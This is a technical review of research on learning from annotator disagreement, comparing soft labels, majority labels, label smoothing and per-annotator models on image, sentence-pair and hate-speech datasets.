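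Votes can also help identify images that a network is likely to misclassify. Zhang and Evans scored each CIFAR-10H image by how far the votes departed from its original label. When an adversarially trained network skipped the 2% of images with the highest scores, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the most that skipping 2% could achieve. These figures imply that the network would have misclassified roughly 85% of the skipped images, compared with about 40% of all images. This method requires no change in training, but it does require votes on the images that the network will be used to classify.

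### A controlled rerun

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh repeated the comparison in 2026, this time with the crowd's actual majority as the single label. They trained ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, from scratch on 8,000 of the photographs and tested it on the other 2,000, repeating this with ten different random seeds. Their baselines included mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same random proportion.

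| Training target | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy against the votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.728 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.626 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.553 | 0.25 |
| Soft label | 86.9% | 0.0185 | 0.510 | 0.39 |
| One sampled vote per pass | 87.0% | 0.0186 | 0.505 | 0.39 |

Soft labels raised accuracy by 1.2 points over majority labels, which is about as much as accuracy varied between seeds. The difference in ECE was almost nine times the variation between seeds. Mixup, which uses no votes, had the highest accuracy but also the worst ECE. It matched the votes less closely than soft labels did in cross-entropy, but slightly more closely in Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares (0.150 against 0.155, where lower is better).

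Each cross-entropy in the table includes the average entropy of the votes, which is about 0.15. A 3–2 vote has an entropy of 0.673, so the low average is another sign of how often this crowd agrees.

The rerun does not show how much of the calibration gain depends on training with votes, because Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did not include temperature scaling among their baselines. Temperature scaling can improve calibration substantially using only single labels. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, it reduced the ECE of a larger network, ResNet-50, from 0.036 to 0.020 on the same photographs. Fitting the temperature to the votes instead of single labels improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003 across three networks, at most about 3%. Tao and colleagues found a bigger discrepancy for their own ResNet-50, whose best temperature was 2.03 for the majority labels and 3.18 for the votes.

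### One vote at a time

For the last row of the table, the training program draws one answer per image at random before each pass through the data, in proportion to the votes, and treats it as an ordinary hard label. An image with 40 votes for cat and 10 for dog is labeled cat on about four passes in five.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's proof that this procedure has the same expected loss as the soft label takes two lines. Let p and q again be the vote shares and the prediction, and let e_y be the hard label with a one on the drawn answer y. Then

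E[−log q_y] = Σₖ pₖ · (−log qₖ), which is the soft-label loss,

E[q − e_y] = q − E[e_y] = q − p, which is the soft-label gradient.

The first line holds because answer k comes up with probability pₖ, and the second because the average of the drawn hard labels is p. Sampling adds noise to the gradient with a variance of 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is 0 for a unanimous image and 0.48 for a 3–2 vote. With the full set of votes, this noise made no detectable difference to accuracy, calibration or loss, but it led to solutions where the loss surface is flatter and slightly improved recognition of photographs that belong to none of the ten classes.

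The equivalence depends on drawing again for every pass. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each draw for 5, 10 or 50 passes, the loss against the votes rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. A plausible explanation is that a network with millions of parameters can memorize a draw that stays the same for long enough. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it cannot memorize the draws. Tao and colleagues found that it worked as well with a single sampled vote per image as with the full distribution. Someone who only wants to recalibrate a finished model to the votes may therefore not need a panel for every image.

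Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also simulated smaller panels by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the full vote shares. Hard labels seemed to have an advantage here, and all twelve comparisons (three versions of the method at four panel sizes) favored them. With five votes, the loss against the full distribution was 0.586 for soft labels and 0.560 for sampled votes. With ten votes, it was 0.579 for soft labels, 0.549 for sampled votes and 0.537 for a variant that cycles through the recorded votes in a fixed order. The researchers suggest that the shares from a small panel estimate the full distribution poorly. The advantage of hard labels did tend to be larger on images where the estimate was worse, but the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16).

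The statistical evidence is weak too. Each comparison uses five seeds, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/32, or 0.031, even if all five agree. Correcting for twelve comparisons would require a p-value of about 0.004, which takes at least eight seeds. The twelve results also share the same soft-label runs, whose loss is oddly higher at 50 votes (0.563) than at 25 (0.539). That gap is about as large as many of the gains attributed to hard labels. The finding is a good reason to try sampled votes on a small panel, which requires nothing extra, but it does not establish that they are better.

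As a control, the researchers shuffled the vote distributions between images before sampling from them. Accuracy fell to 12%, and the loss rose to 2.297, almost exactly the 2.303 a model gets by giving all ten answers equal probability. They conclude that each image must keep its own distribution. That is true, but the control is too severe to be much use for studying disagreement, because a truck that receives a cat's votes also loses its correct label. Peterson and colleagues' class-level labels are a better test of what the individual image's votes contribute. The shuffled network also illustrates a weakness of ECE. Its ECE was 0.029, less than half that of the network trained on majority labels, because its low confidence matched its low accuracy.

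### Asking for probabilities

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* tested whether probabilities from a few people can replace votes from many. The study asked 248 people about 1,000 of the CIFAR-10H images, most of them chosen because the votes were split. Each person named the most likely answer and its probability, could add a second answer with its own probability, and marked any answers they considered impossible. About six people judged each image.

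The researchers then trained three networks on 7,000 images, varying the labels of only 900 of them. Averaged probabilities from six people did about as well as vote shares from 51, with a cross-entropy of 1.37 against 1.33 on held-out votes. When training used one person's label at a time, the order reversed, at 1.28 against 1.29. Both differences are well within the margins of error. The probabilities had a clear advantage only when very few people were available. With one person per image, the loss after an FGSM attack was 12.6 with probabilities and 19.2 with a single vote. (The researchers also tried PGD but found the results too unstable to report.)

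In another control, they gave the 900 images uniform labels, which favor no answer over any other. Calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.203, about the same as with the votes (0.201) and the elicited probabilities (0.203), so marking which images were ambiguous was enough to produce the calibration gains. The uniform labels were clearly worse for predicting which answers people would give, with a cross-entropy of 1.60, because that depends on the details of the distribution.

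*Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) extends the idea to blended images. People estimated the proportions of each blend and said how sure they were. The labels worked substantially better when they reflected this uncertainty.

Using fewer people can take more time in total. People took a median of 32 seconds per image to give probabilities and 1.8 seconds to vote, so six people giving probabilities spent about 192 seconds on an image, while 51 voters spent about 92. A quicker question may work nearly as well. The researchers simulated asking each person for only the two most likely answers, without probabilities, and splitting the label equally between those answers. Cross-entropy was 1.30, barely worse than with the full procedure, and they estimate that six people would need about 77 seconds per image.

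## Sentence pairs judged by a hundred people

Annotators disagree much more often in natural language inference than on CIFAR-10H, where most photographs have one obvious answer. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The answer is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis definitely false, and neutral otherwise. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, but when a hundred people judged the pair later, 93 chose neutral.

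Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) presented the ChaosNLI dataset in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They collected 100 new judgments on each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing only pairs on which three of the original five annotators had agreed. The judges were crowd workers, not experts. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy pairs, and the researchers later blocked 14% of workers for poor results on pairs with a near-unanimous answer.

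The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Some of this is to be expected, because a search for 3–2 votes also picks up pairs that split by chance. A second panel of a hundred judged 200 pairs from each collection and agreed with the first panel's majority on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. The vote shares were more stable, with a KL divergence of about 0.04 between the panels. The best language models of the time, trained on single labels, had a divergence from the human vote shares of 0.47 on SNLI and 0.67 on MNLI. Giving all three answers equal probability would have scored 0.36 on the MNLI pairs, lower than any of the models.

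### Similar accuracy, different probabilities

Kohli (2026) compared training targets on these pairs in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. The model was DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters and had already learned the task from single labels. Kohli trained it further on 2,179 pairs and tested it on 467, using five random seeds. The comparison included label smoothing at five strengths. Smoothing with strength α takes a fraction α of the probability from the majority's answer and divides it equally among all three answers, so α = 0.3 gives 0.8 to the majority's answer and 0.1 to each of the others.

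| Training target | Accuracy | ECE against the majority | Calibration error against vote shares | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Majority label, then temperature scaling | 76.9% | 0.038 | 0.083 | 0.212 | 0.491 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
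| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.068 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft label | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The difference in accuracy between majority and soft labels is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Soft labels had a clearer advantage with models that started out weaker. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.4% for RoBERTa-large, and from 68.4% to 73.9% for a version of DeBERTa with no previous training on the task, possibly because 2,179 majority labels leave such a model with much to learn about where the boundaries between labels lie, and the individual votes supply some of that information.

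Soft-label training minimizes KL divergence directly, so it has an advantage on that measure. Kohli therefore repeated the comparison, using 80 of each pair's votes for training and the other 20 for scoring. Soft labels still did better than the best label smoothing, with a KL divergence of 0.171 against 0.212 and an entropy correlation of 0.577 against 0.417. ChaosNLI does not record who cast each vote, so the same person's votes may appear in both the training and scoring sets.

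### Calibrated to the majority or to the votes

The two calibration columns rank the targets in opposite order. The model trained on majority labels has the lower error when measured against the majority's answers (0.036, versus 0.098 for soft labels), while the model trained on soft labels has the lower error when measured against the vote shares (0.031, versus 0.090 for majority labels). For each of the three answers, the second measure sorts the pairs by the probability the model gives that answer and compares this with the average share of people who chose it. It then averages over the answers, so only the rankings can be compared between the two columns, not the sizes of the errors.

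Kohli explains the reversal with a pair on which 62% of people choose entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction. Suppose a test set contains only pairs with this split, and two models both answer entailment every time.

| Prediction | ECE against the majority | Average gap to the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) | 0.38 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |

Both models are always right when scored against the majority label. The first is only 62% confident, so it appears underconfident by 38 points. The second removes that error by giving the majority label 100% confidence, even though people disagreed.

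Real models make mistakes, so training on majority labels does not push their confidence to 1. The models still overestimate how strongly people lean towards an answer, and with a hundred votes per pair the error is large.

Baan and colleagues use this to argue against measuring calibration to the majority at all. They require that a model that outputs the exact distribution of human judgments count as perfectly calibrated. ECE fails this requirement wherever people disagree, because a model that matches the votes exactly can lower its ECE only by moving away from them. On the SNLI half of ChaosNLI, the majority's average share is 75%, so the exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25.

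They also show how misleading an improvement in ECE can be. They chose the temperature on the test set to give temperature scaling its best chance. Scaling cut the ECE of a RoBERTa model from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The scaled model made very large errors on fewer pairs, but it also matched fewer pairs almost exactly. Vote shares calculated from 20 of the hundred votes came much closer to the full distribution than the model did, with or without scaling.

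The argument depends on its opening requirement, which is reasonable if the model's probabilities are supposed to describe how people would answer. But 62% is too low as an estimate of how likely the answer is to win a majority vote. Baan and colleagues establish that one probability cannot serve both purposes, but this does not rule out measuring calibration to the majority. Neither measure shows how often the answers are true.

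The reversal does not occur in every experiment, either. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitting the temperature to the votes instead of single labels brought the probabilities closer to the votes in all six language experiments. The Brier score improved by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.003 for photographs. Fitting to the votes also reduced the ECE against the majority in five of the six experiments, in one case from 0.155 to 0.060. These models were trained on ordinary pairs, on which people mostly agree. They were probably overconfident on ChaosNLI relative to both the votes and the majority, so softer probabilities helped with both. Kohli trained the majority-label model on pairs that divided people as much as the test pairs did, so it had little overconfidence against the majority to remove.

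### Softening without votes

Label smoothing softens the majority label without using the vote distribution, so it is a useful control for whether the votes matter. In Kohli's experiment, label smoothing at its best strength lowered the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the votes from 0.226 to 0.175, more than half of the improvement that soft labels achieved. Tao and colleagues found something similar for temperature scaling on ChaosNLI. Scaling fitted to majority labels left two language models with calibration errors against the votes of 10.6% and 11.6%, compared with 3.2% and 3.5% when it was fitted to the votes. A version that used no votes, but softened the majority labels by the model's average uncertainty, left errors of 4.2% and 2.7%.

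But smoothing did not help the model recognize which pairs divide people. Its entropy correlation never exceeded 0.489, almost the same as the 0.487 from plain majority labels. With RoBERTa-large, the best smoothing reached 0.366, compared with 0.615 for soft labels. Every smoothed target has the same entropy, so the targets contain no information about which pairs are ambiguous. This weakness shows when Kohli divides the test pairs into three equal groups by how much people disagreed and calculates the KL divergence for each.

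| Training target | Least disagreement | Middle | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft label | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Strong smoothing slightly outperforms soft labels on the most divided pairs, where an even spread of probability is close to the actual distribution of votes. But on the clearest pairs, its error is more than twice that of soft labels.

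Knowing which pairs are ambiguous is useful for a system that can decline to answer. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on ChaosNLI to predict how a crowd would vote. A second model, trained on majority labels, answered only when its probabilities were close to the predicted vote. For sentence pairs, this worked better than declining whenever the second model's confidence was low.

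### How many votes are enough

Few projects can afford a hundred votes per case, so Kohli drew smaller panels from the hundred votes and trained on each panel's vote shares. Moving from majority labels to soft labels based on all hundred votes improved the results, and the table shows the percentage of that improvement achieved with each panel size.

| Votes per pair | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
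|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Ten votes were enough for most of the gain in KL divergence, but entropy correlation needed 20 to 50, depending on the random seed. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mainly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy also depends on the shares of the less popular answers. Another likely reason is that much of the gain in KL divergence comes from generally lower confidence, which label smoothing achieves without any votes.

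Small panels are especially poor at showing how ambiguous a single pair is. Three votes can only split 3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1, and three people judging a pair with the 62/25/13 split would all agree about one time in four. Across the dataset, the entropy of three votes correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all hundred. The correlation rises to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty.

Smoothing the vote counts can partly make up for having fewer votes. Kohli added a third of a vote to each answer before calculating the shares, so that no answer had a share of zero. With ten real votes per pair, this brought the KL divergence to 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 from a hundred votes. The entropy correlation was still lower, at 0.617 compared with 0.640 from a hundred votes.

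The same pattern appeared in DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe. Three votes per conversation gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The exact thresholds may not carry over to other tasks, and they are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kohli used all hundred votes on the validation pairs to decide when to stop training. Because the number of training pairs was fixed, the results do not show whether a project with money for 20,000 votes should collect ten on each of 2,000 pairs or two on each of 10,000.

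### Are the votes the correct answer?

Singh and colleagues compared majority and soft labels on ChaosNLI, on the politeness ratings in POPQUORN, and on 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs they selected to include many divided votes. They trained only a small classifier on top of the large networks that turn the texts and images into numbers, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority → soft | KL divergence, majority → soft | Increase in entropy correlation |
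|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.75% → 55.30% | 0.367 → 0.319 | 119% |
| POPQUORN | 52.00% → 51.98% | 0.430 → 0.361 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10H, hard images | 78.51% → 78.14% | 0.596 → 0.406 | 40% |

Accuracy rose only on ChaosNLI, and from a low starting point, since always giving the most common answer would score about 50%. Singh and colleagues report that KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but their own figures show reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The 32% reduction is for the photographs alone.

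They conclude that where annotators legitimately disagree, the vote distribution is itself the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. The experiments cannot establish this, because KL divergence and entropy correlation both compare the model with the votes, and a model trained on the votes can be expected to score better than one trained on something else. The claim is also limited to legitimate disagreement, and the experiments do not test which disagreements are legitimate.

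The claim is convincing for politeness. If people disagree about whether a message is polite, no further fact could prove one side wrong, so the distribution of opinion is all there is to learn. It still matters whose opinion the panel represents. The photographs are different, because a blurred truck is still a truck even if 40% of people take it for a car. Treating votes on the photographs as the correct answer needs a separate argument.

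Sentence pairs fall between these cases, because some disagreements come from different reasonable readings and others from mistakes. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of the ChaosNLI pairs and explain each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The annotators had given 878 labels in the first round, counting each label once per pair. In the second round, 129 of these lost the support of everyone who had given them. In one premise, a newspaper insert cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and an annotator had accepted the hypothesis that it could cost as much as $5. All four annotators rejected that label in the second round, including the one who had given it.

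Removing those 129 answers reduced the average number of different answers per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement remained. Some annotators may have changed their minds because a colleague's explanation persuaded them, not because they had made a mistake. Even so, the raw votes clearly include errors as well as differences in interpretation, and a model that matches the votes perfectly will reproduce both. Collecting more votes would give a more precise estimate of how answers are distributed, but it would not separate the errors from the differences in interpretation.

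In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical way to separate them. Their basic model attributes an annotator's error to three sources: the difficulty of the case, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and momentary lapses such as those from fatigue. An extended version allows each annotator to have a different true answer. Comparing the two models can indicate whether a task behaves as if it had one true answer for everyone or different ones for different annotators. Combining the votes makes sense in the first case. They tested the approach on the labels collected by Weber-Genzel and colleagues and found evidence for all these sources of error.

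Methods that assume each item has one correct answer can produce targets very different from the votes. Kohli applied one such method, Dawid-Skene, to DICES-350, a smaller set of safety ratings. It gave one answer a probability above 0.99 for 98% of the conversations, although the raters often disagreed. Kohli regards this as a loss of information but acknowledges that it would be the right behavior if each conversation had only one correct rating.

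The premises in SNLI are captions of photographs, so people can judge the same hypothesis from either the caption or the photograph. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five annotators judge each of 225 hypotheses, first from the caption and then from the photograph. Disagreement did not decrease when they saw the photograph. Average entropy went from 0.47 to 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance, so missing visual details were not the main reason people disagreed. But the majority's answer changed on 51% of the pairs, though the researchers had deliberately included many pairs where they expected a change. On 27 pairs, all five annotators agreed on one answer from the caption and on a different one from the photograph. Their votes on the caption are a reasonable target for a model that should judge what follows from the caption, but not for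 one that should judge what was happening in the scene.

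## Offence, irony and sexism: the shared tasks on disagreement

Judging whether a tweet is offensive or a reply is ironic depends even more on the reader than judging whether one sentence follows from another. Since 2021, researchers have run three competitions, called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), on this and other kinds of disagreement. The organizers release examples with every annotator's verdict, teams train models on them, and the organizers score the models on examples whose verdicts they withheld.

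*SemEval-2021 Task 12* describes the first edition, which combined six existing datasets of text and images, including the LabelMe photographs. Only one dataset, on humor, was a matter of taste. Each model received an F1 score against a single correct answer and a cross-entropy score against the vote shares. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. More than a hundred groups downloaded the data, but very few entered, perhaps because the organizers' own baselines were hard to beat.

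### Dropping the single answer

*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), the second edition of the shared task, used four text datasets on hate speech, sexism, abuse and offensiveness. The organisers ranked the 30 teams by cross-entropy and reported F1 only as extra information, because they could not assume that such questions have a true answer.

| Dataset | Items | Votes per item | Unanimous | Best cross-entropy | Organizers' baseline |
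|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 1,120 tweets | 6 | 69% | 0.235 | 2.715 |
| ArMIS (sexism) | 943 Arabic tweets | 3 | 65% | 0.469 | 8.908 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse) | 4,050 chatbot dialogues | 3 or more | 86% | 0.185 | 3.484 |
| MD-Agreement (offensiveness) | 10,753 tweets | 5 | 42% | 0.472 | 7.385 |

The baseline is much weaker than it looks because it gave all its probability to the most common answer. Any dissenting vote would have produced an infinite loss if the scoring program had not capped the penalty. Answering 50–50 every time would have scored 0.693 on all four datasets, and five teams did worse on ArMIS. The entropy of the votes sets the minimum possible score, about 0.22 on ArMIS and 0.34 on MD-Agreement. The best teams were therefore roughly halfway from the 50–50 score to the minimum on ArMIS, and somewhat closer to the minimum on MD-Agreement.

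The top two teams and some of the worst all trained on soft labels, so the choice of target did not determine the ranking. It is hard to tell what did, because seven of the best systems have no accompanying paper.

A good score on single answers did not guarantee a good score on vote shares. One of the two teams with the highest F1 on ArMIS (84.8) came 14th in cross-entropy. The organizers found that the 14 best systems gave the wrong single answer 46% of the time on items where the vote was close to even, so F1 on those items measured little more than luck. In EXIST, a separate 2023 contest on sexist tweets, the team that ranked first on single answers ranked between 14th and 16th on vote shares.

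The third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), dropped F1 and also replaced cross-entropy, because the minimum cross-entropy differs from one dataset to the next. For yes-or-no questions it used the Manhattan distance, which is twice the gap between the predicted and actual share of yes votes. If three of five people call a reply ironic and the model predicts 0.9, the distance is 0.6. For ratings on a scale it used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps the predicted probability would have to move to match the ratings. If everyone chose 6, a prediction of 5 is one step away and a prediction of 1 is five steps away.

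These distances are easier to read, but the Manhattan distance, unlike cross-entropy, can favor a model that is more confident than the evidence warrants. Suppose a model cannot tell ten replies apart, and annotators unanimously find four of them ironic and six not. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model predicts the true average, 0.4, for every reply. The average Manhattan distance is 0.96 at that prediction, but only 0.80 if the model predicts the more common verdict, "not ironic", with certainty every time.

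### Predicting each annotator

The 2025 contest had two tracks. In the first, teams predicted the vote shares for each item. In the second, which the organizers call perspectivist, they received an annotator's identity and had to predict that person's own verdict. There were again four datasets:

- MP has 18,778 replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, judged ironic or not by about five people each, from a pool of 506.
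- CSC has 7,036 conversational responses, rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6 by four to six people.
- Par has 500 pairs of questions. The same four people rated every pair from −5 to 5 according to how far the two questions mean the same.
- VEN consists of the first-round labels that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected on 500 sentence pairs, also from four people, who could choose more than one answer.

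Fifteen teams took part. The table compares the overall winner, Opt-ICL, and the third-placed team, twinhter, with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer or distribution. Lower scores are better throughout, but scores are comparable only within the same row and track.

| Dataset | Vote shares: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter | Individual verdicts: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
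| MP (irony) | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| CSC (sarcasm) | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Par (paraphrase) | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| VEN (sentence pairs) | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL is a large language model that its team trained further on the contest data. To predict an annotator's verdict, its input includes as many of that annotator's earlier verdicts as will fit. The team found large gains from these examples and almost none from the annotator's age, gender and other demographic details. Twinhter, a much smaller model based on BERT, treats each combination of text and annotator as a separate training case.

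Predicting individual annotators' verdicts on irony proved very hard. The winner got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common verdict, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. The organizers suspect that the large number of annotators made the task harder. Results were much better on Par and VEN, where four people labeled everything and the leading systems also used the explanations those people had written for their labels. A moderation system would rarely have such explanations. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest did not measure how well these systems predict the verdicts of new annotators.

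The top three teams all predicted individual verdicts first and then added them up into vote shares. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that understanding how annotators behave improves predictions overall. This is plausible, but their results include two exceptions. On irony, the team PromotionGo tied for first place in the vote-share track without using annotator information. It trained directly on the Manhattan distance and averaged several models. On VEN, another team without annotator information tied with twinhter.

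The approach had done less well in 2023, when a team that gave each annotator an output layer finished 20th. The later change in scoring from cross-entropy to Manhattan distance may be part of the reason. If a model predicts that all three annotators will say yes, the average of its predictions is a probability of exactly 1. If one of them says no, the cross-entropy penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Manhattan distance is 0.67.

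Contest entries differ in many ways, so comparing them is a poor test of the training target. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, compared 14 training methods on six datasets. Two simple methods, training on soft labels and treating each annotator's verdict as a separate training example, did best across their measures. Both did better than objectives the researchers had built from their own new evaluation measures. The two methods' similar results make sense, since they amount to the same target when every item has the same number of votes.

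### Closer on contested comments, further away on unanimous ones

An average over a test set can hide where soft labels help and where they hurt. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) separated these cases using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist, and all three agreed on 66% of the comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator.

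F1 against the majority hardly changed, averaging between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three targets. The Manhattan distance from the votes fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with separate outputs, equivalent to missing the true vote share by 25, 24 and 23.5 percentage points. These differences are small, and most of the individual comparisons were within the margin of error.

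The effect was larger when the comments were split by agreement. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, and moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. This is what would happen if soft labels made a model less sure of everything. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.05 to a comment that no annotator finds sexist and 0.95 to one that two of three find sexist. If both predictions move 0.1 towards the middle, the distance from the annotators rises from 0.1 to 0.3 on the first comment and falls from 0.57 to 0.37 on the second.

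A model that could recognize contested comments would make less certain predictions only for those. Bazaid and Zubiaga therefore measured how often a contested comment gets a more uncertain prediction than a unanimous one, where chance is 50%. Their Arabic models scored 58% to 67%, depending on the target and dialect, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 59% to 60%. Soft labels usually beat majority labels on this test, but never by more than four points.

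Soft labels did better on Kohli's sentence pairs, improving the match even on the pairs that divided people least. One difference is that Kohli had a hundred votes per pair. With only three votes, many comments look unanimous by chance, so some of the harm on "unanimous" comments may be an artifact. Even if a model predicted the whole community's views perfectly, its predictions would look too uncertain on comments selected because three people happened to agree.

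Crowd-Calibrator, the 2024 method for deciding when a model should decline to answer, only matched simpler methods on hate speech but did better on sentence pairs. Small panels may also explain this difference, since each hate speech item had three to five votes.

Soft labels also lowered F1 in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), in which three research assistants marked which of eight emotions they found in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. F1 averaged over the emotions fell from 0.616 to 0.589, while the cross-entropy against the vote shares improved from 0.681 to 0.577. When the soft labels also reflected how intense each annotator found the emotion, F1 rose to 0.607 and the cross-entropy improved further, to 0.548.

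This is weak evidence against soft labels, and it does not concern majority labels. The hard label counted an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it, so the model's F1 score rose when it predicted emotions that only one of the three annotators had chosen. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The largest reported loss in accuracy from soft labels comes from outside this field. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compares training targets for classifying the script of old manuscripts. Over all pages, the difference in accuracy was too uncertain to tell whether hard or soft labels did better. On pages classed as transitional, accuracy was 44% with hard labels and 24% to 28% with soft ones, although the soft-label models matched the experts' distribution of answers much better. Anyone who needs one answer per item should check accuracy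 on borderline cases separately.

### Hateful or merely offensive

HateXplain is a set of 20,148 social media posts that three crowd workers each labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained BERT on it in three ways. Their per-annotator model has an output layer for each of the 106 people who labeled at least 50 training posts, and averages all 106 predictions.

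| | Majority label | Soft label | Per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Confidence when wrong, hateful/offensive splits | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The last row covers posts on which the annotators split only between hateful and offensive, which made up 43% of all contested posts in the test set. Soft labels made the model a little less confident in its mistakes on these posts but did not change its accuracy. The per-annotator model was much less confident, but it also did worse on contested posts. When the majority label was "offensive", its predictions matched that label only 24.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the model trained on majority labels.

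The researchers conclude that no change of training target can fix accuracy on these posts, and that the labels should instead be collected differently, for example on a graded scale of harm. But part of the failure comes from the scoring method. When three people split 2–1, one of them picked at random matches the majority only two thirds of the time, so a model that reflected the panel faithfully would also lose many points. The per-annotator model is at a further disadvantage because it predicts the average view of 106 people but is scored against the majority of three.

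### The minority reading and the careless vote

The case against majority labels is strongest when the people who disagree have something in common. For HS-Brexit, three of the six annotators were Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom, the group that many of the tweets were about, and three were a control group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group did not. The contest data needed a majority label for every tweet, so the organizers labelled 3–3 ties at random. If the panel had included four people from the control group and two immigrants, the same split would have produced "not hate speech" every time.

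Muhumuza and colleagues draw on a 2023 argument by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein that if the people a statement targets are a minority of the annotators, the majority can be systematically wrong about whether it does harm. More votes from the same pool would not correct this error. Keeping the individual votes can reduce the harm to some groups. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) found that training on the disagreement improved fairness in certain configurations without explicit correction for bias.

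A soft label doesn't always protect a minority. If only the two immigrants among six annotators find the tweet offensive, the target is 0.33, and a system that removes posts above 0.5 still leaves it up. The share also depends on whom the dataset builders invited. If the dataset records who gave each verdict, a model can instead predict each annotator's verdict, and whoever uses it can choose the make-up of the panel whose verdict counts. Gordon and colleagues proposed this approach in 2022 under the name "jury learning". It makes the choice of panel explicit, though someone still has to justify that choice.

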